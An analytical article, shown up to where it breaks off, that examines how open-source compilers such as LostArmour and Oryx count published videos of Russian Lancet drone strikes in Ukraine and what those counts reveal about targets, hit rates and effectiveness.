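# Open-source counts of Russian Lancet drone strikes: what they record and what they show

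## Who counts Lancet strikes, and how does a video become a database entry?

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead, can circle while its crew looks for a target, and destroys itself when it strikes. ZALA Aero Group, an Izhevsk drone maker that is part of the Kalashnikov arms group, first showed it at a military exhibition in 2019. Russian forces tested it in Syria in 2020. The first videos of Lancet strikes in Ukraine appeared in July 2022, according to ZALA's *2,000 Lancets have been used by the Russian Army*.

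Most of what outsiders know about its use since then comes from such videos. Russian state media, war bloggers and ZALA itself post them, mostly on Telegram, and volunteers and analysts collect them into databases. Each entry, or recorded strike, is one published episode of Lancet use, whether the drone hit or missed. A launch that nobody filmed or published leaves no entry. The totals are therefore counts of published videos, including the figure of more than 4,000 uses in DefenseMirror's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* (2025).

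### The weapon and its cameras

A crew launches the Lancet from a catapult and controls it from a station the size of a case. The drone has two X-shaped wings, an optical sensor in the nose and a warhead in the middle of the body. Early versions reached about 40 km, and ZALA now reports strikes on airfields at least 65 km beyond the line of contact. Oryx, a Dutch-founded website that documents equipment losses, gave the warhead's weight as 3 to 5 kg and noted that a charge that light may not destroy the target even in a direct hit. This makes the outcome of many strikes hard to judge from a video.

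The Lancet is seldom used alone. In *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) report that a reconnaissance drone, typically ZALA's Z-16, usually searches for a target first, because it can stay in the air for four hours, against the Lancet's 40 minutes. Once it finds a target, it keeps it in view and relays the Lancet's radio signal while an operator flies the munition in by video link. The Z-16's operator then watches the strike and orders another if the first one fails. The Orlan-10 and the SuperCam can also spot targets, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* (2023).

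Kaushal and Cranny-Evans also mention exceptions in which crews sent Lancets out to hunt using only the onboard camera. A British Ministry of Defence summary, reproduced in Ukrinform's *Russia uses Lancets to attack priority targets*, similarly describes a weapon that a pilot flies over enemy territory until a target turns up.

With two aircraft over the target, there are two kinds of footage. The Lancet's nose camera shows the dive, with the target growing until the picture cuts out at impact. The reconnaissance drone shows the scene from a distance, including the explosion and what is left afterwards. Kyiv Independent reproduced an example of each from October 2023: a strike on a parked Su-25 jet from the reconnaissance drone's position, and a dive on a Czech-made Vampire rocket launcher from the munition's own. (Claims that some Lancets choose their own targets lean on footage of the second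 sort.)

Only the reconnaissance drone's camera can show the result of a strike. The Russian military calls such filmed confirmation "objective control", and ZALA uses the phrase for data from the Z-16. Even two views may not make the result clear. Josh Brooks, a former US Marine who analyses combat footage for the website Funker530, described a clip with both views in which a tank was hit, drove on for a while and then pulled over. Brooks judged the outside damage minimal and could only guess why the crew had stopped.

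Video of a Lancet strike often doesn't show the effect on the target, though the drone's approach may always be filmed. In January 2025 LostArmour, the Russian-language site with the longest-running Lancet count, listed 417 recorded strikes as lacking "objective control", meaning footage that confirms the result, according to *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (www1.ru, 2025). Oryx therefore went too far in writing that the effect is "always filmed" because the Lancet has optical guidance for the last stage of flight.

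Oryx's point is stronger when the Lancet is compared with the Kub, an older ZALA loitering munition without that guidance. A Kub doesn't send back video of its final dive, so a strike is only recorded if another drone films it. Oryx had listed 154 hits and misses on Ukrainian equipment by early March 2023, and attributed ten of them to the Kub, three hits and seven misses. The number may be small because few Kub strikes were filmed or because the Kub was rarely used, and the list doesn't show which.

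### The compilers

LostArmour predates the Lancet. Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* calls it a pro-Russian outlet that has tracked losses since 2015, and Kaushal and Cranny-Evans also call it pro-Russia. Global Voices' *Fact Checking the Conflict in Eastern Ukraine* (2015), which questioned the administrators in the first year of the Donbas war, gives the fullest account of the people behind it. At the time, ten people worked on the database, and a few dozen volunteers contributed corrections in the comments. It listed about 700 pieces of equipment, each documented by a photograph or video.

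The administrators told Global Voices that they had started the site because they were exasperated with both sides. Ukrainian officials hid their losses, and the Donbas separatists greatly exaggerated them. The administrators' sympathies were still plain. They called the war a civil war, listed no equipment under a Russian flag, and hoped to influence Ukrainians' view of whether the fight was worth joining. The staffing figures are more than eleven years old and may not reflect the present team, but the practice of tying each entry to an image seems to have carried over to the Lancet count. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Strikes May Have Hindered Lancet Drone Production* describes LostArmour as a forum whose users collect the videos.

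It is harder to say how close LostArmour is to ZALA, the Lancet's manufacturer. The defence journalist David Hambling wrote in November 2024 that the site "has a semi-official role providing data to Lancet makers ZALA" (quoted on the blog Isegoria in *The Lancet operates in a hunter-killer team*, 2025). ZALA's *1,000 Lancets* describes LostArmour more cautiously, as a military analytical portal that counts "openly published" episodes. ZALA uses the figures in its publicity, so both parties have some interest in how they look. But Hambling's remark does not establish that ZALA pays for the count, checks it or supplies unpublished material for it.

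Oryx worked from much the same Russian footage but had different sympathies. Its founders, Stijn Mitzer and Joost Oliemans, had both worked for the investigative group Bellingcat, and the site became widely known in 2022 for its lists of equipment losses. Janovsky, Naalsio and colleagues (2022), who compile the main list, include only losses with photographic or video evidence and warn that the real number is significantly higher. Some observers have suspected a pro-Ukrainian tilt in Oryx's general lists, because more pictures of wrecked Russian vehicles than of Ukrainian ones may reach the internet. This concern hardly applies to Oryx's separate page on loitering munitions, since the Russian side supplied those pictures. But agreement between Oryx and LostArmour is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both depended on what Russians chose to upload.

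Naalsio, one of the named compilers of the main Oryx list, also tallies losses on particular parts of the front. The Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT) calls Naalsio an independent researcher. CIT is a small group of Russian investigators that the opposition activist Ruslan Leviev founded in 2014. Its members left Russia in March 2022. CIT has looked at the Lancet less regularly than Naalsio, and it is open about its politics. Its *Restrictions on the use of Western weaponry on Russian soil* (2024) combines a count of Lancet strikes near Kharkiv with an argument for letting Ukraine fire Western missiles into Russia.

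The same article shows how much a count depends on what its compiler sets out to record. By 28 May 2024 Naalsio had found 29 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed on the Kharkiv axis, at least 16 of them by Lancets. CIT added 15 further Lancet videos that it could place on that axis. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that LostArmour's data for the whole of May gave 108 strikes in the Kharkiv region. These figures are not directly comparable, because the region is larger than the axis, LostArmour's figure runs to the end of May, three days later, and Naalsio was counting losses, which leaves out misses. Some of the gap may also come from videos that nobody could confidently place on a map.

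### From Telegram post to entry

In an early case, in November 2022, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti posted a Telegram video of a drone hitting a small warship, and users soon copied it to Twitter. The War Zone, in *Ukrainian Gunboat Struck By Russian Lancet Loitering Munition*, said the drone appeared to be a Lancet and identified the ship as a Gyurza-M class patrol boat, hit roughly amidships on the port side. It could not establish when or where the strike happened, or the boat's condition afterwards. It added that the video might show Russians using a captured boat for target practice, since Russia was thought to have captured several of this class.

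On Oryx's page the boat became a single line: one Gyurza-M class gunboat, damaged by a Lancet-3M. Several judgements lie behind it.

The compiler first has to name the weapon. Oryx uses its own term, "Lancet-3M", for the improved model, while ZALA uses Izdeliye-51 and Izdeliye-52 ("Product 51" and "Product 52"). In one case, where the weapon missed a tank, Oryx recorded only an "unknown loitering munition". Naming the weapon has probably become harder since. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe Russian crews in 2024 launching Lancets or Scalpels, a different loitering munition, one after another at the same position until one struck.

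The next step is to identify the target and its owner. Oryx's list includes an unknown tank, an unknown vessel and, among the misses, an unknown target. Ownership can be complicated, as with a T-62M tank that Ukraine had captured from Russia and that a Lancet then struck. The War Zone's suspicion about the gunboat was also plausible, since Oryx found two videos of Lancets hitting decoys that it classed as Russian.

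Some compilers put more weight on location than others. CIT's 15 additional videos were all geolocated, meaning someone had matched the terrain in the footage to a place on the map. Oryx's entry for the gunboat gives neither place nor date, and Oryx evidently accepted the video without resolving The War Zone's uncertainty about it.

Double counting is a constant risk because one strike can appear in clips from two cameras, in reposts, and months later in a company compilation such as the one in Funker530's *Zala-Aero Releases Observed Strikes in Ukraine*. Janovsky and colleagues write that they make every possible effort to avoid counting a loss twice. However, a second video of the same howitzer may show a separate strike. Hambling noted that many LostArmour videos show several strikes on one target until it is destroyed.

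Oryx and LostArmour count different units. Oryx listed pieces of equipment, so three Lancets used against one gun should count as one loss, while two guns in one picture count as two (its list has several such pairs). LostArmour counts episodes, and it is unclear whether three Lancets in one video make one episode or three. One episode can also include several targets. In ZALA's breakdown of LostArmour's first 1,000 published episodes, dated 29 January 2024, 1.5% of episodes destroyed more than one target.

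The last step is the outcome, and on this the two main compilers differ.

| What the compiler concludes | LostArmour | Oryx, until early March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Target destroyed | Destroyed | Destroyed |
| Target damaged | Damaged | Damaged |
| Target hit, serious damage unlikely | No separate label known | Struck |
| Target missed | Missed | Missed |
| Result not visible | Without objective control | No label |
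| Decoy hit | No separate label known | Listed apart |

Oryx used "struck" for equipment that it did not believe was seriously damaged, and counted it among the hits. Nine of the eleven tanks on its list are marked "struck", and no other equipment is, which is consistent with the Lancet's light warhead. LostArmour presumably lists most such cases as "damaged", which would then cover anything from a scorched turret to a gun permanently out of action.

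LostArmour's label for unconfirmed outcomes has the opposite effect. When the video cuts out at impact and no second camera recorded the strike, LostArmour can still count the episode and leave the result open. Oryx had no such category, so it had to infer a result or, it seems, leave the video out. It listed the gunboat as "damaged", though The War Zone had declined to judge.

Oryx also excluded hits on buildings and infantry. It is unclear whether LostArmour does the same. The categories in ZALA's breakdown are all types of equipment, including 9% under "other targets", such as special vehicles, boats and aircraft. But videos of strikes on Ukrainian positions do circulate, and ZALA includes some in its own compilations.

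In early March 2023 Oryx stopped updating its loitering munitions page. According to a notice on the page, Oryx no longer counts misses and now adds hits to its list of Ukrainian losses. Oryx gave no reason in the notice. Because a list of losses leaves out drones that missed, Oryx's data since then can't be used to work out how often published Lancet strikes failed. LostArmour was left as the only one of these compilers with a running count of misses.

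LostArmour's coding rules, however, do not appear to be public. The site has a page with a general summary of Lancet strikes, which Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite, but neither they nor ZALA nor the news outlets that repeat its totals quote any rule for telling "destroyed" from "damaged", or for classing a Lancet that blows up in a protective net a metre short of a howitzer. (Oryx did not spell out its threshold for "destroyed" either, though it linked each entry to a picture that readers could check.)

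Even the dates of entries are uncertain. Militarnyi reports that Hambling found the most strikes in LostArmour's 2023 data in July, with 135, followed by August, with 126. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, who used the site in 2026, put the peak in August, with 134. LostArmour may have added strikes later or switched from the date a video was posted to the date of the strike, or someone may have copied a figure incorrectly.

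Others who quote the count also tend to misstate what it measures. In January 2025 www1.ru reported that the Russian military had launched 2,806 Lancets, but that figure was LostArmour's count of published episodes.

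## How many strikes are recorded, against which targets, and with what results?

LostArmour took about a year to collect its first 500 recorded strikes, from the first videos in July 2022 to 3 August 2023. The second 500 took six months, the third three months and the fourth just over two, according to dates that ZALA published. The table adds two later totals and gives the average pace between successive dates.

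| Date | Recorded strikes | Compiler | Average per 30 days since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2023 | 500 | LostArmour | – |
| 29 January 2024 | 1,000 | LostArmour | 84 |
| 26 April 2024 | 1,500 | LostArmour | 170 |
| 30 June 2024 | 2,000 | LostArmour | 231 |
| 12 January 2025 | 2,806 | LostArmour | 123 |
| 20 November 2025 | over 4,000 | ZALA, from "open sources" | about 115 |

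The November 2025 figure is the least certain. ZALA's *From artillery to the navy* credits it to open sources without naming LostArmour, and November 2025 is when DefenseMirror reported on it. The figure is still plausible because it requires a pace only slightly below that of late 2024. It also fits ZALA's *The most promising means of defeat*, a 2025 item in which the company counted more than 80 targets hit in 30 days. At the hit share LostArmour had recorded by January 2025, 115 strikes a month would hit about 90 targets.

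The total seems to have barely changed since. In April, Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* (2026) put the Russian open-source count at around 4,000 strikes. At the 2025 pace, it would have passed 4,500 by then. The newspaper may have repeated the old round number, or far fewer videos may have been appearing. A remark in the same article gives some support to the second explanation. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a Ukrainian drone serviceman, said that Russian videos had not shown long-range strikes on advanced air defences for some time.

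None of these totals is close to a count of launches. Safronov (2026) reported in *Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets* that one Russian unit launched about 100 Lancets on a single sector of the front and hit three targets. If the unit published only its successes, a database would show three strikes.

### The peak month and later revisions

The busiest month was May 2024, when Russia opened a new offensive north of Kharkiv. According to the Conflict Intelligence Team, LostArmour had recorded 285 strikes by 29 May, compared with the previous monthly record of 178 in March. For the whole of May, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans give 302 strikes and www1.ru gives 303. The defence news site Military Africa reported in August 2024 that the monthly figure had fallen to 168 by July.

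The difference between 302 and 303 is trivial, but LostArmour's counts for past months do change. An article from autumn 2023, excerpted on Isegoria, gives 124 strikes for that August, while later writers give 126 and then 134.

LostArmour seems to have revised its monthly counts for 2023 mostly by moving strikes from one month to another rather than by adding new ones, perhaps as volunteers worked out when a video was filmed. Hambling (2024), in *Ukrainian Attack May Have Crushed Production of Russia's Deadliest Drone*, gave 779 strikes for the year, while Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, who consulted the site in March 2026, give 777. Between the two counts, August gained eight strikes, and July must have fallen from Hambling's 135, since August's 134 is now the highest monthly figure. The annual total for 2023 therefore looks fairly stable, but a difference of ten strikes between two months means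 little.

The figures for 2024 are less consistent. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report just over 1,800 strikes for that year and 898 for 2022 and 2023 combined. The sum, about 2,700, is roughly a hundred below LostArmour's total on 12 January 2025. They may have taken the 2024 figure from a slightly earlier version of the database.

### Outcomes

Three snapshots of LostArmour's data break the strikes down by result. Because www1.ru did not report the number of misses for January 2025, that figure is the total minus the other categories.

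| LostArmour's count | 3 October 2023 | 28 February 2024 | 12 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded strikes | 667 | 1,163 | 2,806 |
| Destroyed | 210 (31%) | 363 (31%) | 738 (26%) |
| Damaged | 355 (53%) | 615 (53%) | 1,444 (51%) |
| Missed | 48 (7%) | 92 (8%) | about 207 (7%) |
| Unconfirmed outcome | 52 (8%) | 91 (8%) | 417 (15%) |
| Hits as a share of all recorded strikes | 85% | 84% | 78% |
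| Known-outcome hit share | 92% | 91% | 91% |

(In the first two snapshots the categories add up to two fewer than the total. Nothing in the calculation depends on those two strikes.)

Hits fell from 85% to 78% of all recorded strikes, mainly because the share of strikes with an unknown result almost doubled. The share of misses barely changed. The known-outcome hit share, which excludes strikes with an unknown result, is 91% for January 2025 (2,182 hits divided by 2,389 strikes, which is 2,806 minus 417). That is almost exactly what it was fifteen months earlier.

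Leaving out the unconfirmed strikes means assuming that they succeeded as often as the others, which cannot be checked. The hit share among published videos in January 2025 would be 78% if all 417 were misses and 93% if all were hits. The often-quoted 77.7% counts every unseen result as a failure, so it is the lowest value that LostArmour's labels allow. Army Recognition's *Russia Launches Over 2800 Lancet Drones Targeting Ukrainian Artillery* (2025) wrongly treated the published videos as launches. It also wrongly described the 417 as strikes that "did not achieve target control", apparently because of a misreading of the Russian term for filmed confirmation.

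Of the 1,643 strikes LostArmour added between 28 February 2024 and January 2025, about 326 (20%) had no visible result, up from 8% before. One possible reason is that fewer reconnaissance drones were still overhead to film the aftermath. Ukrainska Pravda reports that Ukraine has stepped up its use of interceptor drones against both reconnaissance drones and Lancets, though it was describing the situation in 2026. Alternatively, Russian units may have posted more clips from the nose camera alone, or LostArmour's volunteers may have become stricter about what they accepted as proof.

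LostArmour listed 375 targets as destroyed among the added strikes, or about 23%, compared with 31% before. Missing footage explains part of this fall, but the destroyed share also fell among hits alone, from 37% up to February 2024 to 31% afterwards, with the other hits recorded as damage.

A change in targets might explain some of this fall. According to the article excerpted on Isegoria, a towed gun is harder to destroy than a self-propelled one because it carries no fuel or ammunition that can catch fire. Towed guns were the target in 23% of strikes up to February 2024 and in about 30% of those added afterwards, but this increase is too small to explain much of the fall. Better protection of Ukrainian equipment or more cautious labelling could also have contributed.

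### Targets

Artillery is by far the largest target group. LostArmour's figures in the table are recorded strikes. ZALA describes most of its figures as targets "destroyed", but they can't establish destruction and are useful here only as a rough guide to what the Lancets were aimed at.

| Target | LostArmour, 28 February 2024 | LostArmour, 12 January 2025 | ZALA, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
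| Towed howitzers (with mortars in February 2024) | 272 | 760 | over 1,070 |
| Self-propelled guns | 255 | 517 | over 600 |
| Multiple rocket launchers | 34 | not reported | over 80 |
| Tanks | 197 | not reported | over 500 |
| Other armoured vehicles | 118 | not reported | over 400 |
| Air defence missile systems | about 160, with radars | not reported | over 80 |
| Radars and communications | included above | not reported | over 200 |
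| All recorded strikes | 1,163 | 2,806 | over 4,000 |

The remaining strikes in LostArmour's February 2024 count were against trucks and other less valuable vehicles (about 10% of the total) and ten vessels. Aircraft are rare targets. ZALA counted three among the first 1,000 published episodes and seven by November 2025. Moving targets were also unusual early on, making up 5% of the first 1,000 episodes. Oryx noted in March 2023 that neither the Lancet nor the Kub was designed to hit moving targets.

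Artillery's share of recorded strikes has been steady. Towed and self-propelled guns made up 45% of all strikes recorded by February 2024 and 46% of those added between then and January 2025. With rocket launchers included, the share is close to half.

This is hard to reconcile with a figure in Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, who write that some 1,300 of the roughly 1,800 strikes in 2024 were against artillery, including rocket launchers. That would be 72%, a sharp shift towards artillery. But by January 2025 LostArmour had recorded only 1,277 strikes on howitzers and self-propelled guns in the entire war, and 312 of those (mortars included) were already in the database on 3 October 2023. At most about 965 can therefore date from 2024, even if we count every strike from the last three months of 2023. Rocket launchers can't account for the gap, as ZALA claimed only a little over 80 of them by November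 2025. Military Africa's snapshot from August 2024 also fits the lower figure, as LostArmour then listed 300 artillery pieces as destroyed and 562 as damaged since the war began.

The figure of 1,300 is almost certainly the total for the whole war. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans argue more broadly that Russia used the Lancet mainly against Ukrainian guns, and that argument does not depend on the figure. But the data do not support the idea that this role grew in 2024.

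Air defence may have become a less common target. Missile systems and radars accounted for about 14% of strikes in LostArmour's February 2024 snapshot, while missile systems, radars and communications made up roughly 7% of ZALA's total in November 2025. The comparison is unreliable because ZALA's categories add up to only about 2,950 of more than 4,000 uses. The rest could be strikes on trucks, strikes with no visible result, or misses.

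### Oryx's smaller count

Oryx's list, which ends in early March 2023, also covers the first eight months. It records 113 hits and 41 misses on Ukrainian equipment, plus six hits on decoys. Excluding ten Kub entries and one miss by an unidentified munition leaves 110 Lancet hits and 33 misses, so 77% of the recorded Lancet strikes hit. If the six decoy hits count as failures, the figure falls to 74%.

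The two databases were of similar size when Oryx stopped. Oryx had 149 Lancet entries, including decoys. LostArmour would have had about 170, based on the 121 strikes its figures imply for 2022 and Hambling's estimate of roughly 25 a month in early 2023. The mix of targets was also similar, with artillery making up 53 of Oryx's 110 Lancet hits, or 48%.

Oryx and LostArmour report different results. Excluding decoys, misses make up 23% of Oryx's Lancet entries, about three times LostArmour's usual share. But Oryx also listed a larger share of hits as destroyed targets, at 67 of 110 (61%) by a tally of its entries, compared with 37% for LostArmour in October 2023.

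LostArmour probably put some of Oryx's misses under "damaged" or "without objective control", or left them out. Early crews may also have been less accurate, but the dates suggest that this doesn't fully explain the extra misses. Oryx had found 33 Lancet misses by early March 2023, and LostArmour had only 48 by 3 October. If LostArmour had recorded the same 33, it would have added 15 misses in roughly 500 further strikes, a rate of 3%. In the next 500 or so strikes, up to the end of February 2024, it added 44, a rate of 9%. There is no obvious reason for the miss rate to have been so low in the summer of 2023 and then tripled.

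In LostArmour's data, the share of strikes with a known outcome that hit their target stayed at 91 to 92% between 2023 and 2025. Another compiler, working from much the same footage, arrived at a figure about 15 points lower.

The difference between a hit and a kill is clearest for tanks. Oryx lists ten tanks hit by Lancets, but only one of them, a T-80BV, as destroyed. It marks the rest as "struck". A Kub destroyed one other tank on the list. By contrast, all eight of the lighter armoured vehicles listed were destroyed. ZALA's total of 500 tanks therefore gives little information about Ukrainian losses, because its announcement doesn't break the total down by result.

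### Kharkiv in May 2024

The offensive that produced the record month is the only case where three counts cover some of the same fighting. LostArmour lists 108 strikes in the Kharkiv region, more than three times the 33 targets in the other two lists combined. Naalsio lists 16 losses to Lancets, and CIT's 15 extra videos show 17 targets.

Differences in scope probably explain most of the gap. The axis was a compact area in the north of the region, where Russian troops crossed the border on 10 May. The region also includes the front near Kupiansk, further east, where the two armies had been fighting since long before then. LostArmour's count also starts nine days before the offensive. CIT did not report checking its videos against LostArmour's entries, so the comparison can't show whether any of the three lists was complete.

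Even so, all three support the view that Russia concentrated its Lancets there. The region accounted for 36% of LostArmour's strikes in May. Artillery also makes up a larger share of targets in the smaller lists than in the national data. Twelve of Naalsio's 16 Lancet losses were guns or rocket launchers, as were nine of the 17 targets in CIT's videos, or 21 of 33 together. CIT explained that Ukraine was not allowed to fire Western long-range weapons into Russia and had to move its own guns closer to the front, within easy reach of Lancet crews across the border. With only 33 targets, though, the difference could also be due to chance.

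## How well do the counts measure the Lancet's effectiveness?

LostArmour's January 2025 hit shares, 78% of all recorded strikes and 91% of those with a known outcome, overstate the chance that a launched Lancet hits its target. Russian units and their supporters choose which videos to post, and they have obvious reasons to prefer successes. This selection bias also makes the number of recorded hits too low, since some hits never reach Telegram.

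### Unpublished launches

In October 2023, when LostArmour had 667 videos, Hambling suggested that they represented "around 2,000 Lancets", according to an extract on Isegoria. His article from the following February gives the basis for this ratio. An unnamed Ukrainian source had put the Lancet's success rate at about 30%, so he inferred a couple of failures or shootdowns for every video.

Hambling also compared the ratio with production. A Russian defence official, Alexei Krivoruchko, had said that Russia made 3,500 drones in 2023. If two-thirds of them were Lancets, that would be about 2,300, or three for each of the 779 videos LostArmour then listed for the year. This is weak support because Hambling assumed the two-thirds share. A share of one half would give just over two Lancets per video. Some Lancets built in 2023 may also have been launched later or not at all.

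The number of Lancets shot down provides another rough check on the ratio. Yuriy Sak, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said in 2023 that Ukraine shot down "at least one or two" a day, or about 30 to 60 a month. LostArmour now lists 134 strikes for August 2023, so a ratio of three launches to each listed strike would require nearly 270 unpublished launches that month. Shootdowns at Sak's rate would explain less than a quarter of them. Either jamming, technical faults, unpublished misses and unpublished hits explain the rest, or the ratio is too high.

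Suppose, though, that the ratio is right and still held in January 2025. LostArmour's 2,806 recorded strikes would then imply about 8,400 launches, of which 5,600 went unpublished. The hit share for all launches would be:

(*h* + (*k* − 1) × *u*) / *k*

Here *h* is the hit share among published strikes (78%), *k* is the number of launches per recorded strike (three), and *u* is the hit share among unpublished launches. If every unpublished launch failed, the overall hit share would be 26%. If unpublished launches hit as often as published ones, it would be 78%, and if they hit half as often, 52%. The lower bound depends heavily on *k*. It would be 39% if *k* were two and 19% if *k* were four.

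The lower bound is close to the Ukrainian source's 30%, but this doesn't confirm either number, since the ratio came from that 30%. The upper bound isn't a strict limit, since some unconfirmed strikes may have hit and unpublished launches may have done better than published ones.

The true figure seems more likely to be in the lower half of the range, because a unit has more reason to hold back a failure than a success. But units are far from withholding every failure. Oryx (2022) noted that Russians also uploaded misses and even strikes on obvious decoys. Some hits must also go unpublished, for instance when Ukraine has jammed or shot down the reconnaissance drone. The ratio probably also varies widely between units. The Russian unit that reportedly launched about 100 Lancets for three hits is far outside anything Hambling assumed.

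The Lancet could be worth its price even with a low hit share. At Hambling's estimate of perhaps $35,000 each, 8,400 launches would cost about $294 million, or roughly $400,000 for each of the 738 targets that LostArmour listed as destroyed by January 2025. An American M777 towed howitzer costs nearly $4 million, although many other targets are much cheaper. The calculation also assumes that every target listed as destroyed was destroyed.

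### Judging damage from a blast

Sam Cranny-Evans interviewed Ukrainian soldiers for RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, which describes the Lancet's lethality as "often insufficient". One officer had seen his gun "destroyed" online several times, though it still worked. This is only one gun, and it isn't clear whether LostArmour had listed it as destroyed, but it shows how a surviving weapon can appear to have been destroyed more than once.

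The labels are probably least reliable for towed guns, because an explosion that hides one in smoke may do it little lasting damage. Towed guns are harder to destroy than self-propelled ones. Hambling pointed out that armies in the Second World War lost self-propelled guns at two to three times the rate of towed ones.

Protective nets cause a similar problem. Kyiv Independent reported in late 2023 that a warhead set off by a net is unlikely to do as much damage as a direct hit, but from above the two explosions may look much the same. Newer Lancets make this harder to judge because, according to Ukrainska Pravda, they carry a laser distance sensor that can detonate the warhead short of the target, so that it works through a net. An explosion in front of a gun may therefore be a failed strike or one that worked as designed.

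Decoys also inflate the count. Oryx could list only the decoys it recognised, and would have recorded a convincing one as a real howitzer or radar.

Sometimes the target was already out of action. The reconnaissance footage in Brooks's *Lancet Drone Strikes Ukrainian Armor* shows a solid hit on a stationary vehicle, but the vehicle's condition before the strike is unclear. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write that during Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, Russian forces often struck and destroyed vehicles that mines had already immobilised. The Lancet can still contribute substantially to such a loss. Watling and Reynolds (2023) note in *Stormbreak*, a RUSI study of that offensive, that many of the immobilised vehicles were repairable, and a second strike could make repair impossible.

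The Lancet's effect can also be hard to separate from that of artillery. According to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, Russian artillery in 2024 usually shelled a position before crews sent in a series of loitering munitions, and might fire laser-guided Krasnopol shells if those munitions failed. A database entry for the Lancet strike might include damage from the earlier shelling, or leave out a gun that a Krasnopol later destroyed.

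Most of these errors exaggerate the damage, but some understate it. A clip that ends at impact can miss a fire that later reaches the ammunition. The counts also leave out injuries to crews, although Cranny-Evans observed that crews often hear a Lancet coming and have time to scatter.

### Repeat strikes and inflated retellings

By June 2025, open-source data recorded 103 Lancet strikes on the M109, an American self-propelled howitzer. NATO countries had delivered more than 160 of them to Ukraine. DefenseMirror's *Russian Lancet Drones Claim Over Half of NATO-Supplied M109 Howitzers in Ukraine* (2025) compared the two numbers and reported that Lancets had destroyed more than half of the guns.

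That conclusion holds only if every strike destroyed a different gun. In LostArmour's January 2025 data, only 26% of all recorded strikes destroyed the target. At that rate, the 103 strikes on M109s would have destroyed about 27 guns, or 17% of those delivered. Oryx's small sample from early March 2023 listed nine M109s as hit, four of them destroyed, a rate that would raise the estimate to about 46 guns, or 29%. Both estimates assume that no gun was hit twice.

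Some M777 howitzers must have been counted more than once or wrongly identified, because the claimed losses exceed reported deliveries. DefenseMirror's *Russian Lancet Drones Knock Out 200 U.S. M777 Howitzers in Ukraine* (2025) repeated ZALA's February 2025 claim that Lancets had destroyed nearly 200 of them, and put deliveries at 152 (142 from the United States, six from Australia and four from Canada). By November 2025 ZALA was claiming more than 260. Later deliveries could account for part of the excess, but a simpler explanation is that Ukrainian crews repaired damaged guns and Lancets hit them again.

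ZALA also seems to have counted strikes as kills in its November total of "more than 1,070" towed howitzers destroyed. In LostArmour's January 2025 data, towed howitzers were the target of 760 of 2,806 recorded strikes, or 27%. The same share of the 4,000 uses ZALA reported would be about 1,080 strikes, including misses and unconfirmed outcomes. At LostArmour's overall destruction rate, only about 285 of those strikes would count as having destroyed their target.

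The match could be partly a coincidence, and ZALA doesn't seem to treat every category the same way. It described more than 600 self-propelled guns as "damaged", including over 100 M109s. The January proportions predict about 740 strikes on self-propelled guns and 570 hits, so ZALA's figure looks more like a count of hits than of strikes. DefenseMirror nevertheless listed the 600 guns as reported "losses" and attributed the claims to open-source data. However, it weakened ZALA's claim about tanks from more than 500 destroyed to more than 500 hit.

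Mistaking videos for launches, as www1.ru did, makes the Lancet look less often used and more accurate than it is. Teal Group, a defence market research firm, wrote that Russia had "launched 662 Lancets" through September 2023, with a claimed hit rate of about 80%. LostArmour had recorded 667 strikes by 3 October, so Teal's figure was almost certainly a count of videos. Hambling's ratio would put the number of launches at about 2,000.

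Secondhand accounts can also make the Lancet look less effective. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) cited RUSI for "several cases" in which Lancet hits failed to damage artillery, and quoted the officer whose gun had survived, but the original remark was about that officer's gun alone.

### What a rise or fall in the count means

LostArmour recorded 180 Lancet strikes for August 2024, 81 for September and 100 for October. By the time Hambling wrote about the decline, in a piece quoted on Isegoria, more than half of November had passed and the count for that month was 24. Hambling attributed the fall to Ukrainian interceptor drones, which were bringing down few Lancets but many of the reconnaissance drones that find targets for the Lancets.

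This is plausible, but the same drones also film the strikes. Without them, Russia may carry out fewer strikes or publish fewer of those it carries out, and either would lower a count of videos. If the only effect had been to lose the drones' footage, clips from the Lancets' nose cameras should have kept the total up while the share of unconfirmed outcomes rose. That share did rise over 2024 as a whole, but without a monthly breakdown we can't tell the two effects apart.

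The November figure was also weaker evidence of a collapse than it looked. United24 Media compared 180 strikes in August with "just 24 in November so far", before November had ended. Subtracting the monthly figures for July to October from LostArmour's later total leaves about 277 strikes between 1 November and 12 January 2025. That is about 114 per 30 days, more than in September or October. Either Lancet use recovered within weeks or volunteers added many November videos late. ZALA (2025) claimed about 200 pieces of equipment destroyed in January and February, which also suggests that any collapse was brief.

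Hambling had a different explanation for an earlier fall, in which LostArmour's count dropped from 126 in August 2023 to the 50s in September and October. He suspected that an explosion on 9 August at an optics plant near Moscow had cut off the supply of cameras. A Ukrainian analyst, Dmytro Snegirev, had linked the plant to the Lancet, citing unnamed Ukrainian special services. Hambling acknowledged that there was no proven connection between the plant and ZALA.

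Kaushal and Cranny-Evans instead connect the August peak with Ukraine's push through Robotyne, in the south. If so, strikes could have fallen because fewer targets were exposed, even if the factory was working normally. Shephard Media took the record count in May 2024 as a sign of stockpiling or faster production, but that was also the month of the Kharkiv offensive. The count alone can't separate the effects of supply, demand and willingness to publish.

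### RUSI's test against shelling reports

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans looked more formally for an effect in LostArmour's data. They compared weekly Lancet strikes in three sectors of the front with shelling events recorded by ACLED, a project that collects reports of armed conflict. If Lancets were replacing some Russian artillery fire, weeks with more Lancet strikes might have less Russian shelling.

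They found a weak relationship of this kind. The correlation was −0.31 in the Donbas over 128 weeks, −0.28 in Zaporizhzhia over 130 weeks and −0.29 in Kharkiv over 129 weeks. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 would be none. Correlations of this size account for only about 8 to 10% of the week-to-week variation.

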